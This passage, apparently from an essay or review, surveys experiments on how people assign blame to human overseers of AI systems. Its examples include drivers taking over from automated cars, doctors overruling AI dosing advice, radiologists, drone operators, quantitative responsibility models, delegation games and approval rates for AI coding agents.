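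Another of their experiments helps to explain why none of the blame in Robyn's case moved to the manufacturer. They added a developer to the story in which the AI system decides to hack. The developer had skipped security tests that might have revealed the problem, and the user had left the system running unsupervised. Participants blamed the user significantly less than in the version without a developer, while the AI system's ratings hardly changed. So blame can move from a user to a company, even when the user has failed to supervise, if participants are told what the company did wrong. Robyn's story described no specific wrongdoing by the manufacturer. To hold it responsible, participants would have had to work out for themselves that a car that requires an instant takeover after a long quiet drive is badly designed.

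### A colleague or an AI system

Often nobody knows which member of a team made a mistake. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies of such cases, with 1,801 participants. In the scenario, a bank employee processes loans with either a colleague or an AI system. An audit finds that the team made an error but not which of the two was at fault. Participants used sliders to divide responsibility between them, with 100 meaning that the employee was fully responsible. In some versions, participants imagined being the employee.

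| Study | Employee | Error | Score when paired with an AI system | Score when paired with a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oneself | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 | Somebody else | Falsified financial information | about 65 | 51.4 |
| 2 | Somebody else | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | Oneself | Loans too large to repay | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | Somebody else | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 |
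| 4 | Oneself | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 |

People assigned the employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI system. They did this even when judging themselves, although they could easily have blamed the machine. They assigned themselves less responsibility than they assigned other people, but the increase was about the same.

Nyilasy and colleagues think participants see the human as the one free to question or override the AI system. If they are right, participants are assuming a control option that the story never mentions. In the second study, ratings of each partner's autonomy accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the employee's score rose on average. But the experimenters measured perceived autonomy and didn't vary it, so participants may have decided whom to blame before they rated autonomy, as in the manual-mode experiments.

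Another explanation doesn't involve the employee's control. Sparrow thought that a machine can't be held responsible for anything. A participant who agrees with him has to move the slider toward the employee, whatever the employee could have done, because the employee is the only partner who can be responsible. The spread of the answers suggests that people disagreed about this. In the second study's story about falsified information, ratings clustered near the middle when both partners were human, and were about twice as spread out when one was an AI system.

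Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister their hypotheses or analyses. The result appeared in all four studies, so it is unlikely to come from selective analysis. However, all four used the same bank. A version in which the employee explicitly can't see or change what the AI system does would show whether the result depends at all on the employee's ability to prevent the harm.

### Blaming oneself for a poisonous mushroom

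In Malle and colleagues' path model, how much someone is blamed for unintended harm depends on whether they should have prevented it and whether they could have. Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues looked for both considerations in *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024), where participants first used an AI system themselves. Participants looked at photographs of mushrooms and decided which to pick, with advice from an app called Forestly. They then imagined that they had trusted the app about a mushroom and given the mushroom to a friend, who was poisoned.

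In the first study, with 410 people, half saw only the app's verdict on each mushroom. The rest also saw a visual explanation, which highlighted the parts of the picture that had influenced the verdict and showed similar examples. An explanation that doesn't make sense could alert a user to a mistake, so the second group was arguably better able to catch one. That group blamed the app slightly less (3.72 out of 7, against 4.15), but didn't blame themselves significantly more (5.53, against 5.34). A second study, with 501 people, tested three kinds of explanation separately and found no significant effect on how much people blamed the app or themselves. These results are weak evidence about how the ability to catch a mistake affects blame, because the story of the poisoning didn't mention any explanation, let alone one that would have revealed the mistake.

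The second study also asked participants whether they could have recognised that the app was wrong. Those who thought so blamed themselves more, but the correlation was only 0.17, so this belief accounts for about 3% of the variation in self-blame. Self-blame correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.25, with how serious participants considered the poisoning.

Capacity played a much larger role in participants' written reasons. Mara and colleagues report that most people justified blame by what somebody should or could have done. One participant wrote that they could have had an expert look at the mushroom, yet may have been quite sure that they couldn't have spotted the error alone. The rating covered only the ability to recognise the mistake, not the ability to get help, so the true connection between capacity and self-blame may be stronger than 0.17. Overseers in other settings could also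 have ways to get help. A nurse who can't tell whether a ranking is right may still be able to ask a doctor.

Participants showed little sign of using the app as a scapegoat. How much they blamed the app was unrelated to how much they blamed themselves, and on average they blamed both almost equally.

### Doctors who overrule an AI system

A doctor normally has the time, knowledge and authority to reject an AI system's recommendation. Mock-juror studies vary whether the doctor rejects it and whether the recommendation was correct.

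Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. In the story, an AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The doctor follows the advice or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

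In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with new American participants and with German adults and doctors. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American courts leave the decision to lay jurors.

| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
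|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI system, gives the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Follows the AI system, gives the non-standard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Overrules the AI system, gives the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Overrules the AI system, gives the non-standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The clearest comparisons are between doctors who give the same dose and do the same harm. In 2020, overruling the AI system cost the doctor 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Departing from the standard dose cost only 0.68. By 2023 the cost of overruling had fallen to 0.42 points among Americans, so it may be shrinking as people learn more about AI, though the two groups could also differ in other ways. (About a third of the people who completed the 2020 survey failed questions that checked whether they had understood the story. Tobia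 and colleagues left them out, but including them doesn't change the pattern.)

Not using the override seems to reduce blame for these doctors. Participants judged following bad advice more reasonable than rejecting good advice, even though the doctor could have rejected the bad advice. This matches the gap between missed and bad interventions in the two-driver cars. The manual-mode studies compared people who had an override with people who had none, so this result doesn't conflict with them. Here every doctor has an override, and the judgments depend on whether using it turned out badly.

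Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues studied radiologists who miss something. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein thinks that missing an abnormality which an AI system found could be legally worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI system involved. AZmed, a company that sells AI software for reading scans, gives the figures. The study had 1,334 American participants, who read that a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer:

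| What participants read about the AI system | Found the radiologist liable: brain bleed | Found the radiologist liable: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| It missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

A correct flag could increase blame in two ways. It gives the radiologist a warning, which makes the case more like that of the nurse who didn't use the button than that of the nurse who had no warning. It also shows participants that the abnormality was detectable, so a careful radiologist could perhaps have seen it unaided.

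AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were less severe when they learned the AI system's error rates. In the brain-bleed story, telling them that half of the system's flags were false alarms reduced the share who found the radiologist liable from 72.9% to 48.8%, according to AZmed, about the same as when the AI system also missed the bleed. The radiologist had the same scan, flag and power to act whether or not participants were told the error rate. Participants seem to have given the flag less weight because such flags were wrong half the time. People can therefore consider the quality of an overseer's information when they are told about it, but participants were not told how good Robyn's information was.

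In a 2026 follow-up, Bernstein and colleagues changed how the radiologist used the AI system. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of mock jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had looked at the scan once, and 53% when the radiologist had looked twice, although the error was the same. Blame fell even though the second look gave the radiologist another chance to catch the abnormality, which suggests that people don't blame overseers in proportion to their chances to prevent harm. Participants probably took the second look as a sign of care. Robyn's ratings may have a similar explanation, if people were judging whether Robyn had been doing the job properly rather than whether doing it would have helped.

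### From ratings to verdicts

Participants in these experiments know that the cases are hypothetical. Awad and Levine note that research on whether this matters has mixed results, and that the clearest differences between hypothetical and real cases concern what people would do themselves, not how they judge others. This gives more reason to trust the ratings of Robyn and the doctors than those in the mushroom and bank studies, where people said how much they would blame themselves. Someone who accepts 56% of the responsibility for an imaginary loan might accept less if their job were at stake.

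The stories also state as fact things that a real inquiry would have to establish. Participants are told that Robyn was thinking about dinner. After a real crash, Robyn might deny it and the car's records might be ambiguous. People would have to decide what the driver could have done before deciding how much that mattered, and they would already have seen photographs of the wreck and read news reports about the driver. The experimenters left these things out to keep the stories comparable, so the ratings don't measure how much they make an overseer seem more able to prevent the harm than they were.

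A trial adds lawyers, expert witnesses and hours of discussion among jurors. An expert could explain how quickly attention fades, much as the error rates showed how reliable a flag was, and the other side's expert could argue that a competent driver would have coped. Tobia and colleagues didn't include experts or deliberation. Many malpractice claims also settle before reaching a jury, although the likely verdict affects the settlement. AJMC (2026) lists the inability to predict real-world outcomes as a limitation of the follow-up on radiologists.

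An overseer needs more than an accurate forecast of jurors' opinions, because these studies start from cases in which somebody has already been harmed. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's risk of liability also depends on how likely the harm is. A doctor who is confident that the AI system has recommended the wrong dose should overrule it, even if jurors would judge the doctor more harshly for doing so if the patient were harmed anyway.

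## What people in the overseer's role feel, contribute and do

The drivers and doctors in those stories are fictional, so nobody can ask them how responsible they feel or check what they could have done. Researchers can do both by putting participants in the overseer's role, as Faas and colleagues did with their simulated delivery drone.

### Six actions, or only one

In the drone experiment, each participant watched ten short flights. Thirty seconds into a flight, an alarm signalled a problem, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six actions appeared. The participant then had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. One group could choose from all six. For the other groups, an AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, which left four, two or one. Faas and colleagues designed the first nine flights so that the right action was always available,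 and the tenth so that every action led to a crash.

Participants then rated their agreement with "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7. People with one action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly. The effect was large, with the number of actions explaining an estimated 35% of the variation in felt responsibility and 21% of the variation in how far people thought they had caused the crash or could have prevented it.

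Even the people with only one action had the option to reject it. They did so in only about 3% of their decisions, and rejecting it would not have solved the drone's problem. An extra option apparently makes people feel little more responsible if it obviously can't help.

Two useful-looking actions may be enough to make people feel fully responsible, but the experiment can't establish that. Each group had about 68 people, who answered a single question about their own responsibility on a seven-point scale. With groups that small, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.6 standard deviations between two groups, so it could easily have missed a gradual rise in felt responsibility from two actions to six.

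The groups also differed in how well they had done in the first nine flights. People with one action had made better decisions, since the only action they could pick was the right one. The others had already crashed more often through their own choices, and may have felt more responsible for the last crash partly because they had learned that they made mistakes.

Faas and colleagues conclude that participants felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. That is true of the first nine flights, but not of the flight that everyone crashed. No action could have prevented that crash, yet participants who had several actions to choose from still felt responsible, presumably because nothing indicated that this flight was different.

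Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to give overseers pseudo-options, which are choices that make no difference. Their results suggest that overseers given such choices could accept responsibility for harm they had no means of preventing. These overseers may also wrongly believe that they could have stopped it.

### Choice and the timing of an action

Psychologists study a related feeling called the sense of agency, which is the sense that one causes one's own actions and their effects. People asked about it directly may give the answer that makes them look good, so many researchers use an indirect measure called intentional binding, which relies on how people judge time. When people press a button and this causes a tone, they tend to perceive the press as slightly later, and the tone as slightly earlier, than when either happens alone, so the two seem closer together.

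In *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency* (Barlas and Obhi, 2013), participants watched a clock hand that went round every two and a half seconds, and pressed a button whenever they liked. A tone followed a fifth of a second later. They then reported where the hand had been when they pressed the button or when the tone sounded. Depending on the block of trials, they could press one assigned button, any of three, or any of seven.

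Calculated from the averages, the binding effect rose from about 12 milliseconds with one button to 30 with three and 67 with seven. Only the difference between one button and seven was statistically significant, and the analysis included just 23 people. About 22 of the 55 milliseconds between those two conditions come from differences in how people timed presses that produced no tone, and so had no outcome to feel responsible for.

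In one experiment, participants chose between buttons that all produced the same tone. If the result holds up, having more options can strengthen the sense of agency even when the choice doesn't affect what happens. *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding* (Barlas and Kopp, 2018) used one to four options and also asked people how much control they felt. It found that the range of choice had an effect separate from whether the outcome matched the action.

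Binding doesn't require alternatives, though. *The Role of Intentional Strength in Shaping the Sense of Agency* points out that the original experiment found strong binding when participants had only one key to press, and suggests that it is enough to intend an action and choose when to perform it. A nurse whose only option is to click "accept" could therefore still have some sense of agency. Binding doesn't measure moral responsibility, or even how responsible someone would say they felt.

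### How much of the outcome comes from the overseer

An overseer's actual contribution is a different matter from how responsible they feel. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate it. They define a person's causal responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know everything the automation observed, concluded and chose. If a tool sorts cases into two kinds and a person makes the final decision, the formula is:

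Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X) = (H(X, Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

X is the person's decision and Y is the tool's output. The entropy H measures uncertainty in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A decision equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain one has an entropy of 0. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about the person's decision that remains after learning the tool's output.

Suppose the triage tool marks half of all patients as urgent and is wrong about 3% of the patients in each half. The nurse can reverse any mark. A nurse who always follows the tool leaves no uncertainty, so H(X | Y) and the score are both 0. If the nurse reverses one mark in ten at random, H(X | Y) is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits. Since H(X) is 1 bit, the score is 47%.

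| What the nurse does | Causal responsibility | Patients wrongly marked in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the tool | 0% | 3% |
| Reverses exactly the marks that are wrong | 19% | 0% |
| Reverses one mark in ten at random | 47% | 12.4% |
| Tosses a coin for each patient | 100% | 50% |
| Always does the opposite of the tool | 0% | 97% |

The formula depends only on how people exercise control, so options they never use don't count. A nurse who always follows the tool therefore scores zero, whether they have no override button, click "accept" without looking, or read every chart and agree with the tool each time.

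The table also shows that a high score doesn't mean the nurse is doing well. Random reversals harm patients but raise the score, so the nurse who interferes at random scores more than twice as high as the one who corrects every mistake. The nurse who always does the opposite of what the tool says causes a disaster and scores zero. The formula measures how unpredictable the nurse's decisions are to someone who knows what the tool said, and unpredictability can be a sign of skill, carelessness or malice.

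Douer and Meyer's theoretical predictions largely avoid this problem because they assume an ideal overseer, who knows how reliable the tool is and makes the best use of it. Even this overseer often contributes little. Their main example is an autonomous weapon whose operator has the final say on every target. The operator's share falls below 20% when the weapon is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as good. But if the operator and the designers disagree strongly about how bad each kind of error is, an ideal operator relies less on the weapon's advice, and the share can rise from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

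The model gives the same result whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless the operator stops it, because both arrangements involve the same information. This matches the judgments of the participants who held nurses in the loop and on the loop almost equally responsible, but only because this version of the model ignores time. An operator who has three seconds to stop an attack can't do everything an operator with a veto can.

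Real people can contribute more than an ideal overseer would. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), students played quality inspectors who judged from a rectangle's length whether an item was defective. A system advised them with a red or green light. Students with a hard version of the task and an accurate system should have contributed a 12% share, but they contributed 46%. They made worse decisions than the system would have made alone, so most of their extra contribution was unhelpful.

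### Measures that consider the harm

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) defines blameworthiness by whether an action makes harm more likely than some alternative would have, and reduces it if the action saves costs. On this definition, the nurse who corrects the tool's mistakes isn't blameworthy, but the nurse who reverses marks at random is blameworthy compared with one who follows the tool, because the error rate rises from 3% to 12.4%.

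Qi and colleagues' rules for dividing responsibility after a particular error are less convincing. They consider systems that refer uncertain cases to a person. If the person gets a referred case wrong and would also have got it wrong working alone, Qi and colleagues assign responsibility to the person. Yet they call such errors "inevitable" and describe them as beyond the abilities of both the human and the AI system. Holding the person responsible is then hard to reconcile with the control condition, unless the person was to blame for lacking the ability.

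Douer and Meyer later extended their own model to single events, where there is no long record from which to calculate entropy. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds a measure of how reasonable a person's action was:

Reasonableness = e^U(action taken) / e^U(best action)

U is the expected utility of an action given what the person knew at the time. The measure equals 1 if the person took the best available action and approaches 0 as the action gets worse. The nurse who had five seconds knew only the tool's ranking, so leaving it unchanged was reasonable. The nurse who read that the man's blood pressure was dropping and did nothing would score close to 0.

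This is much closer to what an inquiry has to establish than the nurse's share of the outcome is. But the number depends on the scale we use for utility. An action that is worse by 750 dollars scores almost 0 if we count utility in dollars and 0.47 if we count it in thousands of dollars. Somebody has to choose the scale, and there is no obvious choice when the harm is a death.

### Following an alarm at a dairy

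*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the original model to a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor indicates that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes the container with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports a full container as empty. Flushing that container ruins the milk, which costs an average of 5,040 shekels. The operator could instead leave the control room, climb a ladder and look inside, which takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels if the alert was right.

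Alerts are right 99.975% of the time. Operators also have some idea of which containers are full, because they connect the pipes that fill them, and they estimate that they are right nine times in ten. Even when an operator thinks that a container is full and that the alert is false, the chance that it is full is only about 0.2%, so flushing it has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for climbing the ladder. The best policy is therefore always to obey the alert. An operator who follows this policy has a causal responsibility of zero, despite having an alternative and being able to use it.

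The three researchers then asked five people at the factory about a case in which the operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. A control-room operator thought the operator in the case had acted mostly correctly and had little responsibility for the loss. The shift supervisor, the quality manager, the chief financial officer and a production worker all held the operator overwhelmingly responsible.

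With only one person from each job, this is closer to an anecdote than a survey. Three of the critics also made a fair point that the calculation leaves out. They said the operator should have consulted the shift supervisor, who had filled that container half an hour earlier. Calling the supervisor would have cost much less than climbing a ladder. On the factory's figures, though, a call that always settled the matter would save about 11 shekels on average if the operator had doubts about the alert, and only 0.14 shekels if not. It would be fair to criticise an operator who suspected a mistake and didn't ask, but the story mentions no doubts, and it is not unreasonable to trust an alert that is almost never wrong.

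### The person at the controls and the person watching

The dairy's operator and managers may have disagreed because they had different jobs and different things to lose. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, compared the two points of view in a controlled experiment. They put 60 engineering students into pairs. In each pair, one student, the actor, did the quality-inspection task while the other sat behind and watched the same screen. Each pair worked with an accurate system and a less accurate one, and then both students rated the actor's contribution from 1 to 7.

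| Who rated the actor's contribution | With the less accurate system | With the accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observers | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Actors' self-ratings fell by 2 points when they had the more accurate system, while observers' ratings of them fell by only 1.1, although observers didn't rate actors higher overall. Observers seemed to allow too little for how much more the actor depended on the more accurate system. When asked to compare the two systems directly, actors said they had relied much more on the more accurate one, while observers thought the difference was smaller.

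With the accurate system, the actors' measured share was 49%, far above the ideal 12%. They seem to have overruled good advice too often, so observers who still saw a substantial human contribution were partly right, though Douer and Meyer treat this view as a bias.

The ratings also measure contribution, not blame, and a wrong answer lost only a point or two in a game. Still, the experiment suggests one way a manager who has watched a nurse work could misjudge the nurse. The manager sees the nurse click "accept" but can't see how much the tool's ranking affected the decision.

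### Do people blame the machine for their own mistakes?

An overseer might try to escape blame by shifting it to the AI system. In the quality-inspection experiment, the less accurate system was exactly as good as the actors at telling defective items from intact ones. Yet actors rated its ability at about 3.7 out of 7 and their own at 4.3. They seem to have taken the system's errors, but not their own, as evidence of poor ability.

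Reviewing research in *Rethinking personhood and agency*, Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026) report that people who think of AI systems as agents tend to feel less agency themselves, even if they have just as much control, and to shift moral blame onto the AI system.

Some evidence points the other way. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) used a version of the dictator game, in which players decide how to divide money with someone who has no say. Whether participants shared the decision with another person or a machine made no difference to how responsible or guilty they felt. The people who imagined poisoning a friend with a misidentified mushroom also showed little sign of using the app as a scapegoat.

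In the drone experiment, people who had only one available action felt much less responsible, but they did not hold the system's developer more responsible. Faas and colleagues report the AI system's responsibility ratings inconsistently, with no change in the abstract and a small change in the results section. In either case, participants did not shift most of the responsibility they no longer felt to anyone else. This is a problem for organisations that want at least one person to feel responsible for preventing a crash.

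People may be more inclined to blame a machine when they have something to lose. The mistakes in all of these studies were imaginary or had very minor consequences, whereas a nurse facing an inquiry has a strong reason to say that the tool was at fault. The nurse's claim may still be true. The actors who had a low opinion of the less accurate system were right that it made many mistakes, but investigators would still have to find out whether the nurse could have noticed this particular mistake.

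### Taking over in time

Drivers of partly automated cars have difficulty taking over when they must do so immediately, which can be dangerous. They may have to work out what is happening before they can decide what to do.

The drone overseers had an easier job than a driver. They knew every flight would have a problem, they had 17 seconds between the alarm and the deadline, and the screen listed the possible actions. The groups with more than one action still found the task challenging. They were beginners, and professionals would probably have done better, but an alarm doesn't guarantee that an overseer will choose well before the deadline.

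### Trusting the advice too much, or too little

Overseers with enough time may still accept bad advice. Psychologists call excessive reliance on automated advice "automation bias". *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, which is about selecting job applicants, suggests that one cause may be diffusion of responsibility, in which people who share a task feel less responsible for it and unconsciously leave part of it to their partner, even if the partner is a machine. If so, a hospital can't assume that a nurse will check an automated tool's work as carefully as the nurse would do it alone.

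By contrast, the students in the quality-inspection experiments trusted the accurate system too little. Unlike typical overseers, they saw after every decision whether they had been right and could improve their chance of winning a cash prize by scoring better. People evidently don't always defer to machines, so it would be wrong to excuse every overseer by claiming that deference is inevitable.

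Hindsight is an unreliable basis for blaming an overseer. An overseer who follows a tool that is right 97% of the time will sometimes let a harmful mistake through, and one who often overrules it will cause harm by doing so. Either way, someone can say afterwards that the overseer should have done the opposite. Blame is fairer if it depends on whether the overseer had reason to doubt the tool in that case.

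### Approving and interrupting AI agents

Users of AI agents can make hundreds of oversight decisions in a day. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software, can ask its user for permission before it acts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic suggests that reviewing them can become a habit, and uses the figure to argue for automating most approvals.

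An approval rate of 97% doesn't show that people have stopped checking. If 3% of requests were dangerous, users could reach that rate by rejecting exactly those requests, or by rejecting 3% at random and stopping only about 3% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. To judge whether approval is a real safeguard, we would need to know what share of the harmful requests users reject.

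Many users stop approving an AI agent's individual actions, according to data Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain News reports that this rises to over 40% by the time people have used the agent for 750 sessions, but that they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

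Experienced users seem to be moving from being in the loop to being on it. They approve fewer actions in advance and step in more often while the agent is working. This suggests they haven't simply stopped paying attention, but it doesn't prove they supervise better. Someone who approves each action can reject a bad one without interrupting, so new users may have less need to interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that the default settings at the time required approval for every action, so part of the drop in advance approvals may reflect people adjusting the product to suit them.

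The most important difference between these users and the nurse when judging blame is who chose the arrangement. A programmer who turns off approvals on their own computer has exercised control by delegating. If the agent then deletes a customer's files, the programmer may have derivative responsibility, like a manager who switches on the triage tool. An employee whose company sets the agent to run without approval has made no such choice. Neither has an employee who formally approves everything but receives requests faster than anyone could read them.

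## Games with real money: who is punished when a decision is handed over

Rating an imaginary driver's blame at 90 out of 100 costs a participant nothing. Economists often use a different measure, costly punishment, in which participants give up some of their own earnings to reduce someone else's. A purely selfish participant would never do this in a game that strangers play only once, so those who do presumably object to something. They may object to what the other person did, but some people may pay just because someone else has more than they do.

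### Delegating an unfair choice

In *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), students in Zurich played in groups of four for 20 points, each worth 3 Swiss francs, then about $2.40.

1. Player A chooses between a fair split, which gives everyone 5 points, and an unfair one, which gives A and player B 9 points each and two recipients 1 point each. Alternatively, A can delegate the choice to B.
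2. If A delegates, B must choose one of the two splits.
3. One recipient, selected at random, can pay 1 point to take up to 7 points in total from the other players.

Recipients decided in advance how many points they would take in each possible situation. When everyone got 5 points, they took almost nothing. These are the average deductions after an unfair split:

| Who chose the unfair split | Taken from A | Taken from B |
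|---|---|---|
| A | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| B, after A delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |

Delegating the decision to B reduced A's punishment by 69%, and most of that punishment shifted to B. Together, A and B lost about 5 points whether or not A delegated. The rules may partly explain this. A recipient could take no more than 7 points in total, so taking more from B could mean taking less from A. When A chose the unfair split, 29 of 71 recipients took all 7 points from A. In a rating study, by contrast, a participant can give both a driver and a manufacturer the maximum rating.

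Players seem to have expected this. Only 17% of A players delegated when recipients couldn't punish anyone, compared with 56% when they could. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, with an expected 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. When other students played ten rounds, recipients kept sparing delegators, and A players delegated more often in later rounds.

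Recipients took 1.31 points from an A who delegated and 0.75 from a B who never got to choose. Bartling and Fischbacher explain the difference by A's neglected opportunity to guarantee a fair split, which B did not have. This resembles blame for an unused option, but A also decided to delegate. As in the story about the car owner who "had chosen" the autonomous mode, blame for the unused option can't be separated from blame for that decision. The difference is also small compared with the 3.96 points that recipients took from a B who made the unfair choice.

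### Responsibility as a change in probability

Bartling and Fischbacher propose that a player's responsibility for an unfair split depends on how much their move raised its probability. Suppose that a share α of As choose the unfair split, a share δ delegate, and a share β of Bs choose the unfair split when they can. Before anyone moves, the probability of an unfair split is p = α + δβ. If A delegates, B chooses the unfair split, and β is at least p, their shares of responsibility are:

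A's share = (β − p) / (1 − p)

B's share = (1 − β) / (1 − p)

In the experiment, α was 17%, δ was 56% and β was 40%, so p was about 39%. Delegating raised the probability of the unfair split from 39% to 40%, and B's choice raised it from 40% to 100%. This makes A about 2% responsible and B 98%. An A who chooses the unfair split directly is fully responsible.

This new measure explained 42% of the variation in punishment, more than measures based only on the outcome (21%), on how unkind each player's action was (29%), or on a combination of the two (37%). But it underestimates the punishment of delegators, who received about a quarter of the punishment that recipients gave the pair, not the 2% it implies.

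We can also apply the measure to overseers. If people expect a nurse with a working button to correct nine bad rankings in ten, a nurse who does nothing raises the probability of harm from 10% to 100%. The nurse with five seconds could not have changed the probability, so that nurse's share is zero. On this measure, a button that people know is useless should add nothing to blame.

### A delegate who cannot be fair

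Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary*, tested what happens when the delegate has no fair option. The experiment, described in Oexl (2012), *Three Essays on Incentives in Small Groups*, had 236 participants in California. Player A could give each of the four players $5, or choose an unfair split with $9 each for A and B, $2 for one recipient and nothing for the other. If A delegated the choice, B could decide only which recipient got the $2. In a second version, B could only click a button that made the computer pick one of the two unfair splits at random. As in Zurich, a recipient could pay to reduce the other players' earnings, here giving up $1 to take away up to $7.

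| B's role | Who was in charge of the unfair split | Taken from A | Taken from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses who gets the $2 | A | $2.58 | $0.95 |
| Chooses who gets the $2 | B, after A delegated | $1.92 | $1.72 |
| Only clicks the button | A | $2.17 | $1.06 |
| Only clicks the button | B, after A delegated | $1.64 | $1.20 |

Delegating to a powerless intermediary still reduced the punishment of the delegator, A, but only by about a quarter, compared with 69% in Zurich, where the intermediary, B, could have been fair.

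Recipients also took nearly twice as much from a B who had to choose between two unfair splits. Bartling and Fischbacher's measure can't explain this, because an unfair split was already certain before B chose. Recipients who got nothing did not take significantly more from B than those who got $2, so they don't seem to have punished B for picking them as the victim.

When B could only click, B's punishment rose by 14 cents, which could easily be chance. Only 32 recipients played this version, compared with 81 in the other, but a rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that the difference between the 14-cent and 77-cent rises is real. People apparently punished B for having a choice, even between equally unfair results, and not just for pressing the button.

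Suppose an override button only lets the nurse swap the bleeding man with another patient who is just as ill, so somebody will die either way. If Oexl and Grossman's result carries over, people will blame this nurse more than one who can only click "accept", and they will blame the manager who set up the queue less than if the manager had chosen the order personally. The nurse with five seconds never exercised any control, unlike the B who had time to choose and did. In that respect, the five-second nurse is more like the B who could only click, whom recipients mostly did not punish.

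Delegators may be punished less even when nobody else takes the blame. A's punishment fell by 53 cents in the version with the click, though the evidence for this drop is weaker. In *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, Coffman (2011) likewise found that third parties punish people less for keeping money from a poorer player if an intermediary is involved, even a completely passive one. A hospital might therefore attract less anger for a bad queue just because a nurse stands between it and the patients.

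Using an intermediary can also backfire. In *Shifting Blame*, Garofalo and Rott studied decision makers who announced their decisions through a spokesperson. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both people more for an unfair split if the spokesperson announced it. Spokespersons were more likely to express regret, and recipients seem to have taken this as an attempt to shift blame.

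### Why people punish less for what someone couldn't control

When someone had no choice, people may go easy on them because they see no sign of bad intentions, think the person played a smaller part in causing the harm, or think nothing better could have happened. Martin and Cushman (2016), in *Why we forgive what can't be controlled*, separated these explanations by asking participants to rate from 1 to 9 how much punishment people in stories deserved, without having them pay to punish anyone.

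In one story, a doctor can give a patient with hearing problems a treatment that works 66% of the time or one that works 33% of the time. If the patient doesn't recover, the doctor can publish a prestigious paper. Some participants read that the doctor chose one of the treatments. Others read that the patient was allergic to one treatment, so the doctor had to use the other.

When people in such stories took the worse option but no harm resulted, participants gave them a punishment of 3.26 if they had chosen it and 1.69 if they had been forced to take it. This supports the first explanation, because choosing the worse option revealed bad intentions. But when people took the better option and it failed, those who had chosen it still got more punishment (2.93) than those who had no choice (2.43). Bad intentions can't explain that difference, because choosing the better treatment is a sign of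 good intentions.

To test whether participants were imagining a better outcome, Martin and Cushman replaced the worse treatment with a placebo that could not have worked. This table compares ratings from the two kinds of story, always after the better option had failed:

| Rating | Alternative might have worked: chose | Alternative might have worked: forced | Alternative useless: chose | Alternative useless: forced |
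|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the outcome | 4.72 | 2.96 | 5.19 | 3.11 |
| Caused the harm | 3.64 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.50 |
| Deserves punishment | 2.73 | 2.33 | 2.43 | 2.13 |

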